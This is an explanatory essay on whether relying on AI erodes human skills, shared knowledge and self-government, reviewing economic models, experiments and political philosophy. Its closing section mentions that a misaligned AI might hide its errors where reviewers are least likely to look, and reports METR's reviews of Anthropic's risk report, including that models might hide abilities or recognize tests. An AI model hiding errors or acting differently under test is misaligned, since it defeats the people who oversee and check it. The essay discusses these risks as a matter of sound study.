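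Yao looked for the effect of a ban outside board games, among 10,419 people who practiced on the programming site Codeforces. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among people with no link to two elite contests that prohibit AI, those who showed more of these signs improved slightly less, by about 18 rating points. Among people who had reached those contests, the signs had no clear relationship to improvement. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI do their practice. If so, a ban helps identify people who have learned, but these data don't show that it causes anyone to learn.

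### Business, where the adviser comes to the meeting

Companies generally don't ban AI from the boardroom. An executive can ask a chatbot for a pricing strategy and adopt it the same afternoon, much as a chess student can press a button to see the engine's move and then play it.

Executives also get far worse feedback than chess players. Suppose one strategy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. Someone would need to try each almost 400 times to have an 80% chance of telling them apart by results alone. A chess player can have an engine evaluate about 35 moves after one game, but an executive may make only a handful of major acquisitions in a career. Bad advice could therefore go unnoticed for years. On the other hand, executives who learn little from their own decisions also lose less by delegating them, so the argument about practice is weaker here.

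*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of AI business advice, a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. Some of them, chosen at random, received an assistant built on GPT-4. The published version of the paper reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly beforehand did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well "may have benefited by over 15%".

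The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but followed different parts of it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* attributes the losses to weaker performers lacking the judgment to filter out generic or misleading suggestions. This is plausible, though a struggling shop may also have less money to carry out good advice properly. Newer models probably give bad advice less often than GPT-4 did, which would reduce the harm.

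If the explanation is right, judgment remains valuable when advice is easy to get, because people need it to choose among suggestions. People whose judgment had weakened would then benefit less from AI, or even do worse with it. But Otis and colleagues measured how businesses did while their owners had the assistant. They didn't test whether the owners had become better or worse at running a business without it, so the trial provides no evidence on link 3, that unaided performance falls.

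Other experiments on managerial decisions have the same gap. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measures how much people rely on advice when they have it. Participants played city managers who made a forecast, received advice from AI or a human expert, and then revised the forecast. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people acting as hiring managers judged candidates before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They had one piece of information about each candidate that they knew the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's reasoning made them trust it more and use their own information less. This matters because a manager's main contribution may be to know something the machine doesn't, but the effect might end once the AI is taken away.

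Studies of other professional work are slightly more relevant. Yao cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving. Yao also discusses the trial in which AI improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not, on average, that of junior ones. After three months, the juniors' unaided scores were more often either good or poor than those of juniors who had not had AI. So some juniors may have learned from AI while others relied on it instead of learning, a difference that an average would hide.

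### War and government

Armies and companies already practice strategy against people who play the enemy or the competition. Gaessler and Piezunka point out that good training partners are scarce and expensive, and AI could make them plentiful. In an example they report from a military trainer, soldiers practice capturing territory. Older simulated enemies each follow a simple routine, but AI enemies can coordinate and respond to what the soldiers do.

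Training officers against simulated opponents is the use of AI in strategy that most resembles chess training, and it is probably the most promising. Its weakness is that a simulated general may behave quite unlike the real one, whereas a chess program plays by the same rules as a tournament opponent. Even with identical rules, chess players who trained with machines became worse at exploiting human blunders. Officers could similarly learn to beat a simulation and still be surprised by how a real enemy fights.

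Political leaders have also begun to ask AI for advice. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI tools in his work (also covered in Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese*, 2025). He said he often wanted a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that he didn't share sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT" and said that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it.

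Both sides have a point. A leader who forms a view and then asks for the case against it is using the machine as an opponent, and may reason better as a result. A leader who asks what to do is pressing the button. The public usually can't tell which has happened, and the leader may drift from one to the other, as the chess students did. (This is different from help with wording. In November 2026 photographs showed an aide to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT to make a speech "a little more emotive", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*. The government said it had not used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026).)

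No one knows whether such advice weakens a leader's own judgment. It is hard to find a trial that gave AI advice to managers, military officers or policymakers and later tested their strategic judgment without it. Such a trial would be feasible with military staffs, who already play war games. Researchers could give some teams an AI adviser for several months of exercises, withhold it from others, and then have every team play without one.

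## How private choices to delegate can drain shared knowledge

In Fourie's model, an author who delegates too much later has weaker judgment, and so has some reason to stop. Link 4 is about losses to a whole society, many of which fall on people other than the one delegating. When a programmer has AI fix a bug, or a law firm has it do a trainee's work, the choice may be sensible for whoever makes it and still leave everyone else knowing less. Economists have built two models of how this could happen, one about knowledge that people share with strangers and the other about know-how that passes from experienced workers to beginners.

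### Knowledge as a by-product

A good decision usually needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the case at hand. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient. People often learn both from the same effort. A doctor who puzzles over a strange case may also come to understand the disease better.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) point out in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that the person who makes this effort receives only part of its benefit. The doctor gains from curing the patient, but anything the case adds to medical knowledge mostly helps other doctors. If AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to work through the case, and medicine loses a small contribution. Because every doctor faces the same choice, these small losses can add up.

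In the model, each period brings a new cohort of people who have to estimate two quantities. One is the same for everybody and stands for general knowledge, and the other concerns the person's own case. An estimate succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth. Getting one's own case right is worth nothing without getting the general part right too. People choose the level of effort *e* at which a little more would cost as much as it gained them:

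Δ · *G*(*X*) · μ · *g*(*p* + μ*e* + τ) = *e*^(α−1)

The symbols here are slightly simpler than the paper's:

- *X* is the community's stock of general knowledge, expressed as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its best estimate.
- *G*(*X*) = 2Φ(√*X*) − 1 is the chance that an estimate of precision *X* succeeds, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of *G* is *g*, which falls as precision rises.
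- Δ is the extra value of getting both estimates right.
- *p* is the precision people start with about their own case, μ is what each unit of effort adds to it, and τ is what AI adds.
- α, which is above 1, sets how steeply the cost of effort rises.

People gain more from effort when they have general knowledge. A doctor who understands diseases, for example, gets more out of examining a patient. Accurate AI reduces the gain from effort, because someone who already has a good answer benefits little from improving it.

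The stock of general knowledge then changes from one period *t* to the next according to

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + λ*Ie*ₜ) + Σ²

where *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort yields. Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. New diseases, laws and software make old knowledge less useful, so the stock shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

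### One step, and where it leads

The numbers in this example are invented, because Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate any of these quantities. Δ, μ and *p* are all 1, α is 2, λ*I* is 5, Σ² is 0.2, and *X* starts at 1.

Without AI, the effort that satisfies the first equation is about 0.144. The cohort adds 5 × 0.144, or 0.72, to the stock of general knowledge, raising it from 1 to 1.72. Changes in the world then cut it to 1.28, so the stock still grows overall. With AI of accuracy 3, effort is about 0.018. The cohort adds 0.09, and after the same changes the stock falls to 0.90.

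After many repetitions of the step, the stock settles at about 1.66 without AI and 0.57 with it. The table gives the long-run results for four levels of accuracy.

| AI accuracy (τ) | Effort | General knowledge (*X*) | Right about the general part | Right about their own case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.166 | 1.66 | 80% | 72% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.071 | 1.17 | 72% | 85% | 61% |
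| 2 | 0.032 | 0.82 | 63% | 92% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.57 | 55% | 95% | 53% |

People do best with moderately accurate AI, and counting their effort against the benefits doesn't change how the accuracy levels rank. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare generally rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate, given a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own case. Once advice is good, improving it helps only slightly, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more because less of it remains. For some values of the model's parameters, the best accuracy is zero, so any accuracy above that does harm in the long run.

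When AI of accuracy 3 arrives in a community that has never had it, the first cohort inherits all the old general knowledge and gets both parts right 77% of the time, up from 58%. Each later cohort inherits less, and by the eighth the success rate has fallen to just below 58%. An experiment on the first cohort would find a large benefit, which would be real for that cohort but would not last.

### When decline becomes a trap

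AI of accuracy 3 reduced this imaginary community's general knowledge by about two-thirds. Acemoglu and colleagues call a total loss "knowledge collapse". In their model, communities already close to collapse are pulled into it only when the elasticity of effort is above 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% smaller reward would cut effort by about a third. The elasticity equals 1/(α − 1), so it was 1 in the example.

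The number 4 comes from comparing the effort a community needs to maintain its knowledge with the effort its members choose when knowledge is already scarce. Changes in the world destroy roughly Σ²*X*² of a small stock *X* each period, so the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*². The reward for effort is proportional to *G*(*X*), which is proportional to √*X* when *X* is small. The effort people choose is therefore proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity, and this exponent equals 2 when the elasticity is 4.

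If *X* falls to a hundredth of its level, the effort needed to sustain it falls to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 1, the effort people choose falls only to a tenth, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, the effort they choose falls to a millionth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

With an elasticity above 4, a community has a tipping point. If its general knowledge starts above that point, it settles at a high level, and otherwise it falls toward zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy the high level no longer exists, so knowledge falls toward zero wherever it starts. A small improvement in AI could then cause a very large loss. With an elasticity below 4, knowledge declines gradually and approaches zero only as AI's advice becomes perfect.

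The threshold also depends on how closely contributions follow effort. If a community's general knowledge grew with the square root of each person's effort, even a small effort would contribute a relatively large amount, and the threshold would be 8.

This is much more conditional than the version that spread online. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) complain about posts claiming that AI is mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge.

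### The proposal to blur AI's advice

If too much accuracy does harm, a regulator could limit it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider adding random noise to AI's advice about individual cases. In the example, noise with a variance of 2/3 would cut the AI's accuracy from 3 to 1 and raise the long-run success rate from 53% to 61%. For communities with a tipping point, the researchers propose suppressing such advice completely until general knowledge recovers, then allowing it up to a permanent cap. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the suppression a temporary moratorium.

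The proposal is hard to accept as it stands. The proof uses average welfare over an endless future to compare policies, so the harm to patients who get worse treatment during the moratorium counts for nothing, however long it lasts. A regulator would also need precise values for quantities that nobody has measured. In a very large community with a tipping point, the best accuracy is at least 80% of the accuracy that causes complete collapse, so a modest error could be disastrous.

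Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that countries competing over AI are unlikely to agree on a cap. Accuracy is also hard to define in a rule, since a system can be accurate about some things and not others. They think limits or warnings within particular professions would be more feasible.

A less painful remedy is to increase *I*, so that more people pool what they learn. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. Kallel and El Louadi prefer this remedy, as does the economist Thiemo Fetzer. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that markets pay for private predictions but underpay the work of checking and sharing knowledge, and wants universities, public agencies and civic bodies to do more of that work.

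Pooling has limits too. In very large communities, the level of AI accuracy that general knowledge can survive grows only with the logarithm of *I*, much as the benefit of extra learners did in Henrich's model of Tasmania. The effect of pooling also depends on whether one system does it or several. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In the model, separate systems, each trained on local or specialized data, reliably helped people learn. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one subject.

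### Experts who keep producing knowledge

In the main model, everyone is alike and adds to general knowledge only by accident. Real communities also include people who add to it on purpose. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, compares them to grandmothers, who in every human society studied have kept working for the young long after having their own children. AI that solves cases gives a senior doctor no reason to stop writing guidelines or training residents, because the doctor doesn't do those things to solve a case. If even a few such people keep contributing, general knowledge can't fall to zero.

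The mathematics supports Robbins more strongly than one might expect. Suppose that in the earlier example a small group keeps supplying a twentieth of what the community contributed before AI, and everyone else stops contributing. General knowledge then settles at about 0.43, roughly a quarter of its old level. It falls less than contributions do because a smaller stock of knowledge loses a smaller share of itself each period.

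A quarter may still be too little. People would get the general part right about 49% of the time, down from 80%. Robbins also has to assume a continuing supply of experts. Today's senior doctors learned by working through cases, and if AI takes over that work, fewer people may be ready to replace them in thirty years.

Robbins proposes giving senior practitioners permanent jobs checking AI's output in their own fields, with the authority to turn the errors they find into new standards and training data. This would use existing expertise but would not by itself produce more experts.

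### Machines that produce knowledge

AI can also add to general knowledge. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use.

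In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate AI advice about individual cases still lowers it. In practice, the same models have been getting better at both giving advice and adding to general knowledge, so Kallel and El Louadi let AI's contribution grow with its accuracy. General knowledge can then rise as AI improves.

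In the example, when AI has an accuracy of 3, people contribute little to general knowledge. To keep that knowledge at its old level of 1.66, the AI would have to contribute about 87% of what people used to.

That may already be realistic in parts of mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Acemoglu and colleagues expected AI to make real discoveries in fields like this, such as games and formal proofs. In most of law, medicine and public policy, people find out slowly whether an idea was right, and often disagree afterward. The Riemann proof, though, first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed a 76,000-line version posted five days later. The proof is now on record, but the model is about knowledge that people can use in their decisions, and few people could learn much from even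 the shorter version.

AI may also get worse if it trains on too much of its own output. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes how the rarer parts of human work then disappear from what the AI produces. In the paper's model, each person gains by using AI, but widespread use can leave everyone worse off because the AI's quality declines. Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, get their result even if the AI's advice stays as accurate as ever.

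The model's result depends partly on the assumption that good advice about a case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. This is probably too strong. A patient who takes the right pill gets better without knowing how it works. An AI agent that also supplied the general knowledge, or simply did the job, could leave people well off but ignorant. They would have trouble telling when the agent was wrong, but that is a different problem from the one in the model.

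### How sharply people cut back

Whether any real community is near the trap depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody appears to have measured. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times, and counting how often members share explanations, documentation and solutions in public. They admit that this would measure how contributions respond to adopting AI, which is not quite the quantity in the model, and that people might respond differently over decades. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents another theory in which people work less as AI improves and stop entirely once it is good enough, but it doesn't measure the elasticity either.

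A rough calculation suggests that an elasticity of 4 is high. The Chinese students in the study of school records cut their homework time by about 30% after they took up AI. If their elasticity were 4, an 8% fall in the reward for effort would have been enough to cause that cut. A chatbot that can do a whole assignment surely reduces the reward by more. If it halved the reward, the elasticity would be about 0.5.

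Homework is an awkward test because teachers set it and parents may supervise it. Unsupervised people might cut back more. Professionals might cut back less, since they risk their licenses and reputations if they stop paying attention. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about compulsory medical training, which guarantees a minimum of learning. A low elasticity would rule out the trap, but general knowledge could still decline. In the worked example, the elasticity was 1 and general knowledge fell by two-thirds.

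### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The best-documented decline in shared knowledge is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most, and newer users accounted for most of the decline.

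*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined which questions had disappeared, using an AI system to classify 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Easy questions declined mainly on popular subjects, where chatbots had plenty of training data.

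These figures are shares of a shrinking total. If the number of questions fell by more than 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too, and those are the most likely to add something new. Easy questions were also useful, even though somebody had probably answered most of them already, because beginners could answer them and get corrected.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed the people involved from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. They sorted active users by whether questions or answers made up at least 80% of their earlier posts.

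| Earlier role | Questions asked | Answers given | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Mostly answered | No significant change | Fell | Rose |

People who had mostly asked questions began giving answers that read more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted fewer of those answers. Experienced answerers asked more about new and emerging topics but gave fewer answers. That is a problem for Robbins, whose argument depends on experts continuing to contribute when AI arrives. They may have had fewer questions to answer, but even then, experts' contributions can depend on beginners asking questions.

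It is unclear how much knowledge the world lost. Programmers may now be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents, where, as Kallel and El Louadi point out, researchers can't see it. The public can't see it there either, so some of the public benefit is gone even if the knowledge still exists. Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people go more for company than for answers, had no comparable decline, so people don't seem to have lost interest in online communities generally.

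In Kallel and El Louadi's version of the model, AI's advice should eventually get worse in fields where people stop contributing. Programming is an obvious place to look for this, but so far AI has become far better at it. Stack Overflow is good evidence that people share less when a chatbot can help them, but not yet that programmers know less or that AI's advice has worsened.

### Beginners without the best teachers

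Stack Overflow can store only what people can write down. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) examines what happens to tacit knowledge when AI takes over beginners' work.

In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each working expert needs several novices to do routine tasks, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they worked for. The least skilled experts can't afford to hire anyone, so their skills die out, while the skills of the best spread to several successors each. Over the long run, output grows each period by a factor of

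*n*^θ

where *n* is the number of novices per expert and θ, between 0 and 1, reflects how far the very best experts stand above the rest.

Now suppose that machines take over a share *s* of the novices' tasks. Top experts hire fewer novices, and the rest find jobs with less skilled experts, learn less from them, and later have less to teach. After *t* periods, output relative to what it would have been is

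(*m*/*h*)^(*sn*) · (1 − *s*)^(θ−1) · (1 − *s*)^(θ*t*)

The first factor is a gain, because machines (productivity *m*) do the tasks better than novices (productivity *h*). The second is also a gain, because experts who previously couldn't hire anyone now can. The third starts at 1 and shrinks every period.

In Ide's illustration, each expert has 1.7 novices, machines are twice as productive as novices and take over about 29% of novices' tasks, and θ is 0.5. Output immediately rises by 68%, but growth per period drops from about 30% to about 10%. By the third period afterward, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the machines. Nobody loses a job and every novice still gets hands-on practice, so the slower growth comes entirely from changes in who teaches whom.

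A novice might gain enough from working with a top expert to make the position worth paying for. But novices have no savings, and no bank will accept future know-how as security for a loan. They can only offer to work for very little, and automation makes that work less valuable to experts, who then have too little reason to keep the positions open. As in the doctor's strange case, the person who decides to use AI bears only part of the resulting loss.

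An October 2025 version of the paper estimated that automating 5% of entry-level work would lower long-run US growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and that automating 30% would lower it by 0.35 points. After 30 years, income would be between 1.5% and 10% lower than otherwise. The June 2026 version leaves these figures out of its main text, and they are best read as a guide to scale. Even under the higher estimate, society's know-how would still grow, only more slowly.

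Ide also describes ways automation could help. If it saves experts enough time, they can take on more projects and hire more novices overall. Technology that creates new work for novices speeds up growth. Automating tasks that teach nothing, such as formatting slides, doesn't harm learning. An expert with fewer novices may also teach each one better. The model leaves out the possibility that novices could learn some tacit knowledge from AI, which Ide suggests as a subject for later work.

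Studies outside AI support the idea that early colleagues matter. Ide cites a study of a large company where young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Another study found that economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterward.

### What has happened to entry-level hiring

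If AI is displacing beginners, junior employment should fall relative to senior employment, and several studies that Ide reviews have found this. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) estimated that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, with no change for senior staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found a 16% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both studies accounted for several other economic changes that might have explained the difference.

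These are relative declines, so they don't mean that 9% or 16% of junior jobs vanished. Other researchers have reached different conclusions. One study found that young workers' employment and wages rose after AI became widespread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think its data may be too coarse. In Brazil, AI seems to have displaced young people in administrative jobs and helped those in production. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots spread widely and changed how people organized their work, but hardly affected their pay.

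None of this tests Ide's mechanism directly, because the number of junior jobs is a poor measure of how well people are taught in them. A law firm that cuts its trainees from ten to six does little damage if the other four learn just as much elsewhere. Press reports describe graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, as Ide's model predicts. But researchers have not yet followed these graduates to see whom they work with or what they learn.

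## From weaker skills to weaker self-government

Link 5 is the claim that citizens need to write and reason well themselves in order to govern themselves. One objection is that even if AI leaves fewer of them able to do so, their government might not get worse. Machines could do the drafting and analysis, and the laws might even improve. Philosophers considered much the same question in the nineteenth century, but about a wise ruler instead of a machine.

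### The case against a good despot

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attacked the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. Mill grants that such a despot might provide good laws, honest judges and light taxes, and know every district in detail. He objects that the result would be one extraordinary mind "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people."

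Mill argues that most people think hard about something only if their conclusions may have some practical use, and under a despot their conclusions about public affairs have none. They would still have to think about their private business, a few scholars would study for pleasure, and officials would learn their jobs. Everyone else would know politics only as people know a craft they have never practiced. They would also stop caring about their country because they would have nothing to do for it. Within a few generations the nation would decline and become unable to resist a worse ruler. Mill thinks the mild rule of Augustus did this to the Romans, who then put up with Tiberius. He concludes that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one.

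Mill's account of motivation is plausible, but his only evidence is one reading of Roman history and a sweeping remark about "Oriental" peoples. He also admits that a despot could avoid much of the harm by allowing a free press and letting towns run their own affairs. But the public would then form its own opinions, and the despot would eventually have to give way to them or suppress them.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, thought citizens learned to govern themselves through practice in town meetings and political associations. In *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840), he compared town meetings to primary schools, because they bring liberty within ordinary people's reach, and called political associations great free schools. He observed that a man with no interest in affairs of state will get involved when someone proposes to run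 a road past his land, and will then have to deal with his neighbors. Tocqueville feared a mild, watchful government that would spare citizens the trouble of thinking. He doubted that elections would protect them enough, because people who have given up managing their own affairs are unlikely to choose their rulers well.

There is some modern evidence that public duties teach people to take part. John Gastil and colleagues compared American jury records with voting records and found that people who had seldom voted became more likely to do so after deliberating on a criminal case. Higher turnout doesn't show, though, that they reasoned any better about whom to vote for.

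Mill and Tocqueville cared more about making decisions with other people and living with the results than about composing prose. A resident loses little of that practice by having a chatbot write a letter to the council about where a road should go, but would lose nearly all of it if an AI chose the route.

Unlike Mill's subjects, the resident also has a reason to think, because the letter might change the council's decision. In national politics this incentive is weak even without AI, because one voter among fifty million has hardly more influence than a despot's subject. Local duties are therefore more valuable, and Mill concludes in the same chapter, *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government*, that participation "even in the smallest public function" is useful. AI could weaken the incentive further, as Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe, because someone who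 already has a good answer gains little by working one out.

### Enfeeblement

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) supposes that engineers have learned to build AI that reliably serves people's interests. Even then, people could become "a race of lotus eaters", growing feebler as machines take over managing civilization. The machines might choose to stand back so that people have to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, so people may shortsightedly design machines that help a little more than they should. The chess students who pressed the answer button more often each week, despite knowing they relied on it too much, behaved much as Russell would predict.

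In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell estimated that the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years, or about ten years each, learning and teaching so that civilization could continue. No generation could skip this work, because a book can store knowledge but can't use it. Machines can do both, which gives people less reason to spend those ten years.

The trillion-year figure is less alarming than it looks, because it counts the time spent maintaining knowledge over all of history, and nobody would have to repeat all of that. A generation that wanted its skills back would need closer to ten years per person, provided it still had good records or machines to learn from. Russell's argument about motivation is stronger, since people who live comfortably may never decide that relearning is worth the effort.

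Russell takes this future from E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. People live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. When it begins to break down, they complain to a committee and then get used to each new defect. Eventually it stops and they die, because nobody understands the whole of it. They are vulnerable partly because they depend on a single Machine that no one can repair. A society with several suppliers and a few thousand good engineers would be much safer, even if everyone else were just as helpless.

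In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people learn moral skills through practice, much as they learn a craft, and that machines can take that practice away. Someone who leaves the care of an aging parent to a robot may miss chances to learn patience. Vallor thinks technology could also strengthen moral skills, depending on how people design and use it.

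Ess (2025), an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, applies this to democracy. Citizens need patience, courage and above all practical judgment to take part in public life, and they acquire these by using them. Ess expects AI to replace people who exercise judgment for a living, such as judges and the officials who decide who qualifies for a benefit. Some would then lose the skill, and later generations would never form it, which Ess calls "no-skilling". An official who has interviewed hundreds of claimants probably learns something that the rules leave out. But Ess is making a prediction, and the experiments with chatbots have mostly tested tasks such as fractions, coding and writing cover letters, so they provide little evidence about courage or patience.

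### Losing influence with every skill intact

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that people often confuse with the one about skills. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without failing. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove this dependence and weaken deliberate steering too. A strike, for instance, achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software.

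Competition makes the change hard to refuse, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. People's loss of influence in one area also spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying for rules that let them replace more.

Self-government could weaken even if no one lost a skill. Every adult in a country might write and reason as well as Mill did, while AI does nearly all the work and its owners pay nearly all the taxes. The government would then no longer need its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and officials would have less to fear from ignoring their complaints, however well written. This resembles Stasavage's account of early states, in which rulers consulted their people when they needed their help to collect taxes.

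Countries that live on oil offer a partial test, because their governments also get money without taxing people's work. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. The effect is disputed, and it may depend on how strong a country's institutions were before it found oil. Norway, for example, was already a stable democracy and has remained one. An economy run by AI would be a much larger change than oil wealth. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labor has stayed at about 60% of US GDP for over a century, whereas in their scenario it falls toward zero.

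In their account, lost skills speed up this process but aren't necessary for it. If people expect AI to take over a task, they and their employers have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes them more dependent on AI when it arrives.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". The scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that might slow it down. People who think AI is about to take their livelihoods will organize, vote and protest, perhaps well before it can do so. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance but expect economic pressure to wear it down, so the disagreement is about how strong the resistance would be. Skills therefore matter indirectly, because the citizens in the imaginary country could at least see what was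 happening and argue for a different way of sharing power, while a less able public might not.

### Coping when machines fail

People might still need a skill once machines have it, because machines may fail, somebody may have to check them, and people still have to decide what they want the machines to do. Each reason calls for different skills, in a different number of people.

Governments, like factories, face the problem Bainbridge described, in which an operator has to take over in an emergency. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the computer systems of Ireland's public health service. Staff went back to pen and paper, which they could do because enough of them knew how to run a clinic without the software. The service needed about four months to recover fully.

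Most of the work of self-government is less urgent, and a legislature can usually postpone a bill if its chatbot is down for a day. A longer outage would be more serious if every ministry relied on the same system. Control of the service would also matter, since a company or a foreign government might withdraw it just when a country needed it. A government could also cut off the opposition while keeping the service for itself.

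For most purposes, though, a trained reserve would be enough if AI systems failed. A country needs some officials who can draft an emergency law without AI and some judges who can write a ruling without it, just as it needs a few people who can restart a power station. The risk of failure justifies training professionals without AI from time to time, but it gives most people little reason to write their own emails.

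### Checking the machines

Machines that never break down can still give bad answers. Whether people need to stay good at a task to catch those answers depends partly on how often the machines are wrong. Suppose an office reviews 1,000 AI drafts a year, 50 of which contain a serious error, and its staff catch 90% of the errors, so five get through. If better AI cuts the number of errors to 10 but the staff have lost practice and catch only half, five still get through, because the improvement in the AI has offset the loss of skill.

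The sum assumes that errors are accidental. It would be misleading if an AI had aims its makers didn't intend, a problem researchers call misalignment, because a misaligned system might put its errors where people were least likely to look. The argument therefore depends partly on how far developers can rule out misalignment.

In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"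 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This fairly brief review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that the models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes. It also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of the assessment.

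In November METR examined a different danger with much more access to the company's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Reassurance based on the limits of what models can do becomes less reliable as they improve, so people who can check AI will still be needed for some time.

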